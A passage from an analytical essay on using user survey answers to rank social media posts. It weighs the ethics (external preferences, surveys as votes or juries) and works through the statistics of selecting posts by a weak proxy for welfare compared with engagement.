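Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion. In 1977 he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social welfare, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He later excluded all external preferences, meaning preferences about how other people should be treated.

How far this objection applies to "good for the world" depends on what respondents mean. If people object to a photo of two men getting married because they disapprove of the couple, demoting the photo lets that disapproval limit how many people see it, which is what Dworkin wanted to prevent. But someone who objects to a fake cancer cure is probably predicting that patients will be harmed. The company can use this prediction as evidence about the patients' welfare without giving any weight to what the respondent wants for them. The patients'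 own ratings might not reveal the harm.

So the company can avoid double counting if it treats the answers as evidence of harm and ignores those that only express disapproval. But users tap the same button to give either kind of answer. To tell them apart, the company would at least need to ask a follow-up question about who would be harmed and how.

### Answers as votes

A company could stop claiming to measure welfare and instead present the survey as a vote by its users. Voters don't have to be experts, and they are free to vote out of disapproval. Cunningham and colleagues treat legitimacy as a benefit of surveys separate from any ability to predict retention.

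But a vote has to meet its own standards. Respondents should know that their answers help decide what other people see. The company should choose the question before it knows which wording produces the result it wants, and publish the rule it uses to demote posts based on the answers. The vote also needs some protection for minorities, because a majority could otherwise hide posts like the wedding photo.

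Predicted answers are hard to defend as votes. Few people would accept an election in which officials used a model to fill in ballots for everyone who didn't vote. Inverse propensity weighting is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but in an election it would mean counting some ballots fifty times. Personalised predictions resemble voting even less, because an election produces one result that applies to everybody.

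A jury may be a better comparison, because twelve people decide on behalf of everyone else and nobody has to predict what the others would have said. However, jurors hear evidence and discuss it, while survey respondents answer in seconds. A company that wanted this kind of legitimacy could pay a random panel of users to study and decide a general question, such as whether to demote posts that promote miracle cures, and then train a model to apply the panel's rule to individual posts. The model would still make mistakes, but users could check its decisions against a published rule and appeal.

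The two defences also conflict over strategic answers. Exaggerating to push a post down is an error if the answer is a measurement, but a normal use of the answer if it is a vote. A company that wants honest reports may therefore prefer not to tell respondents how it uses their answers, although a fair vote requires telling them.

Demotion may need less justification than either defence assumes. Harsanyi writes that people are generally free to refuse to help with activities they consider bad for the person involved. They have no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, for example, though they have no right to stop him drinking by force. Similarly, a platform that demotes a post declines to promote it but leaves it available to anyone who looks for it. This argument is persuasive when users can easily find the post elsewhere, but weaker when most people would only come across it in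 the feed.

### How much a weak measure can deliver

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the question does ask about welfare. If a platform picks the 1% of posts with the highest predicted answers, and predictions follow a bell curve, these posts will average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. How much better they are for users depends on two correlations:

| Quantity | Calculation | Gain (standard deviations) |
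|---|---|---|
| Predicted answers | | 2.67 |
| Real answers, if predictions correlate with them at 0.2 | 0.2 × 2.67 | 0.53 |
| Welfare, if real answers correlate with it at 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.53 | 0.27 |

Nine-tenths of the apparent gain disappears. Choosing the posts with the highest predictions partly selects for posts that the model overrates. Choosing by users' actual answers has the same problem, because users overrate some posts too.

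The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. None of the platforms has published a correlation between survey answers and a post's effect on welfare, and the true figure may be much lower. The result is also measured in standard deviations of posts' effects, and one standard deviation may be tiny because most posts hardly affect anyone's life. That would help explain why ranking experiments rarely detect a change in well-being. A survey term with a small weight in the value formula also selects posts far less strictly than picking the top 1% does.

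Using the answers as a target can make them an even less reliable measure of welfare. Partnership on AI mentions Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric changes its meaning when people use it as a goal. If creators learn to get favourable answers without making better videos, the correlation between answers and welfare might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The gain in welfare would then fall from 0.27 to 0.11, even if predictions and answers looked as good as before.

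The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that predictions, answers and welfare all follow bell curves and that the relations between them are the same at the extremes as in the middle. The relations may differ at the extremes: higher answers might go with better posts across most of the range, but the very highest might go to posts that flatter readers or promote miracle cures.

The other assumption is that the prediction bears on welfare only through the answer. Among posts that users would rate equally, a higher prediction must not go with better or worse effects. Models built on engagement predictions can easily violate this. Suppose the predicted answer is simply predicted engagement, and that among equally rated posts the more engaging ones are worse for people because they keep them up at night. In standard deviations, the relation might be:

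welfare = 0.54 × answer − 0.21 × predicted engagement + other influences

For the top 1% of posts, better answers add 0.54 × 0.53 = 0.29 to welfare. But these posts are also 2.67 standard deviations above average in predicted engagement, which subtracts 0.21 × 2.67 = 0.56. Welfare falls by 0.27, as much as it rose in the first calculation, though the two correlations are still 0.2 and 0.5. The company would see better survey answers in a live experiment and declare the model a success.

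The harm from engagement doesn't have to be large to cancel the gain. At a correlation of 0.2, it only has to be a fifth as strong as the beneficial effect of the answer. With a less accurate model, an even smaller harm would be enough.

Predicted answers can correlate positively with users' actual answers, and actual answers with welfare, without predictions correlating positively with welfare. If the first two correlations are 0.2 and 0.5, the third could be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.95. Cunningham notes a similar pattern in platforms' own data, where engagement and quality both tend to increase retention but are often negatively correlated with each other.

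The same assumption can also fail in a way that favours surveys. Suppose half the variation in answers comes from passing moods and careless taps, which the model can't predict and which have no bearing on welfare. If predictions are related to welfare only through people's stable opinions, the correlation between predictions and welfare will be 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the gain will be 0.53 instead of 0.27.

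### When a weak measure still beats engagement

No platform can rank posts by their true effect on welfare, so defenders of surveys can fairly reply that the alternative, engagement, is also a weak measure. But platforms can predict engagement much more accurately.

Suppose predicted engagement correlates at 0.6 with actual engagement, which correlates at 0.1 with welfare. If predicted engagement is related to welfare only through actual engagement, picking the top 1% of posts by predicted engagement raises welfare by 2.67 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16, less than the 0.27 from predicted answers. If engagement correlates with welfare at 0.2 instead, the gain is 0.32, more than from predicted answers. The engagement model in this example is three times as accurate as the survey model, so picking posts by predicted answers raises welfare more only if survey answers correlate with welfare more than three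 times as strongly as engagement does.

Platforms usually add a survey term to their formula without dropping engagement, and this is an easier test to pass. By Cunningham's formula for weighting two signals, with welfare in place of retention, the survey term deserves a positive weight if its correlation with welfare is greater than the correlation of predicted engagement with welfare, multiplied by the correlation between the two predictions. If predicted answers correlate with welfare at 0.10 and predicted engagement at 0.12, the best combination gives these gains:

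| Correlation between the two predictions | Gain from engagement alone | Gain from both, with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At 0.8 the survey term adds nothing useful, and at 0.9 its best weight would be negative. A survey model whose predictions mostly duplicate engagement is therefore of little use, even if the survey answers are good evidence of welfare.

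Companies usually judge the weights by retention, but retention can't measure welfare. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep opening the app as long as they expect to gain anything, so a user whose welfare per session has fallen from 10 to 1 still comes back.

Measuring well-being directly would be better but expensive. Participants at Partnership on AI's workshop discussed paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly, perhaps daily, so that a platform could track how their opinions change as the ranking changes. The workshop report also describes measuring people's well-being before and after a product change and comparing the difference with that of people who don't use the product.

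A company could also keep one question out of its training data. For example, it might rank videos by predicted "worth your time" answers, then ask a random group of users the next morning whether they were glad they had spent the time. If in-feed ratings rose while next-day answers got worse, the company would have good reason to reduce the weight of predicted survey answers in its ranking.
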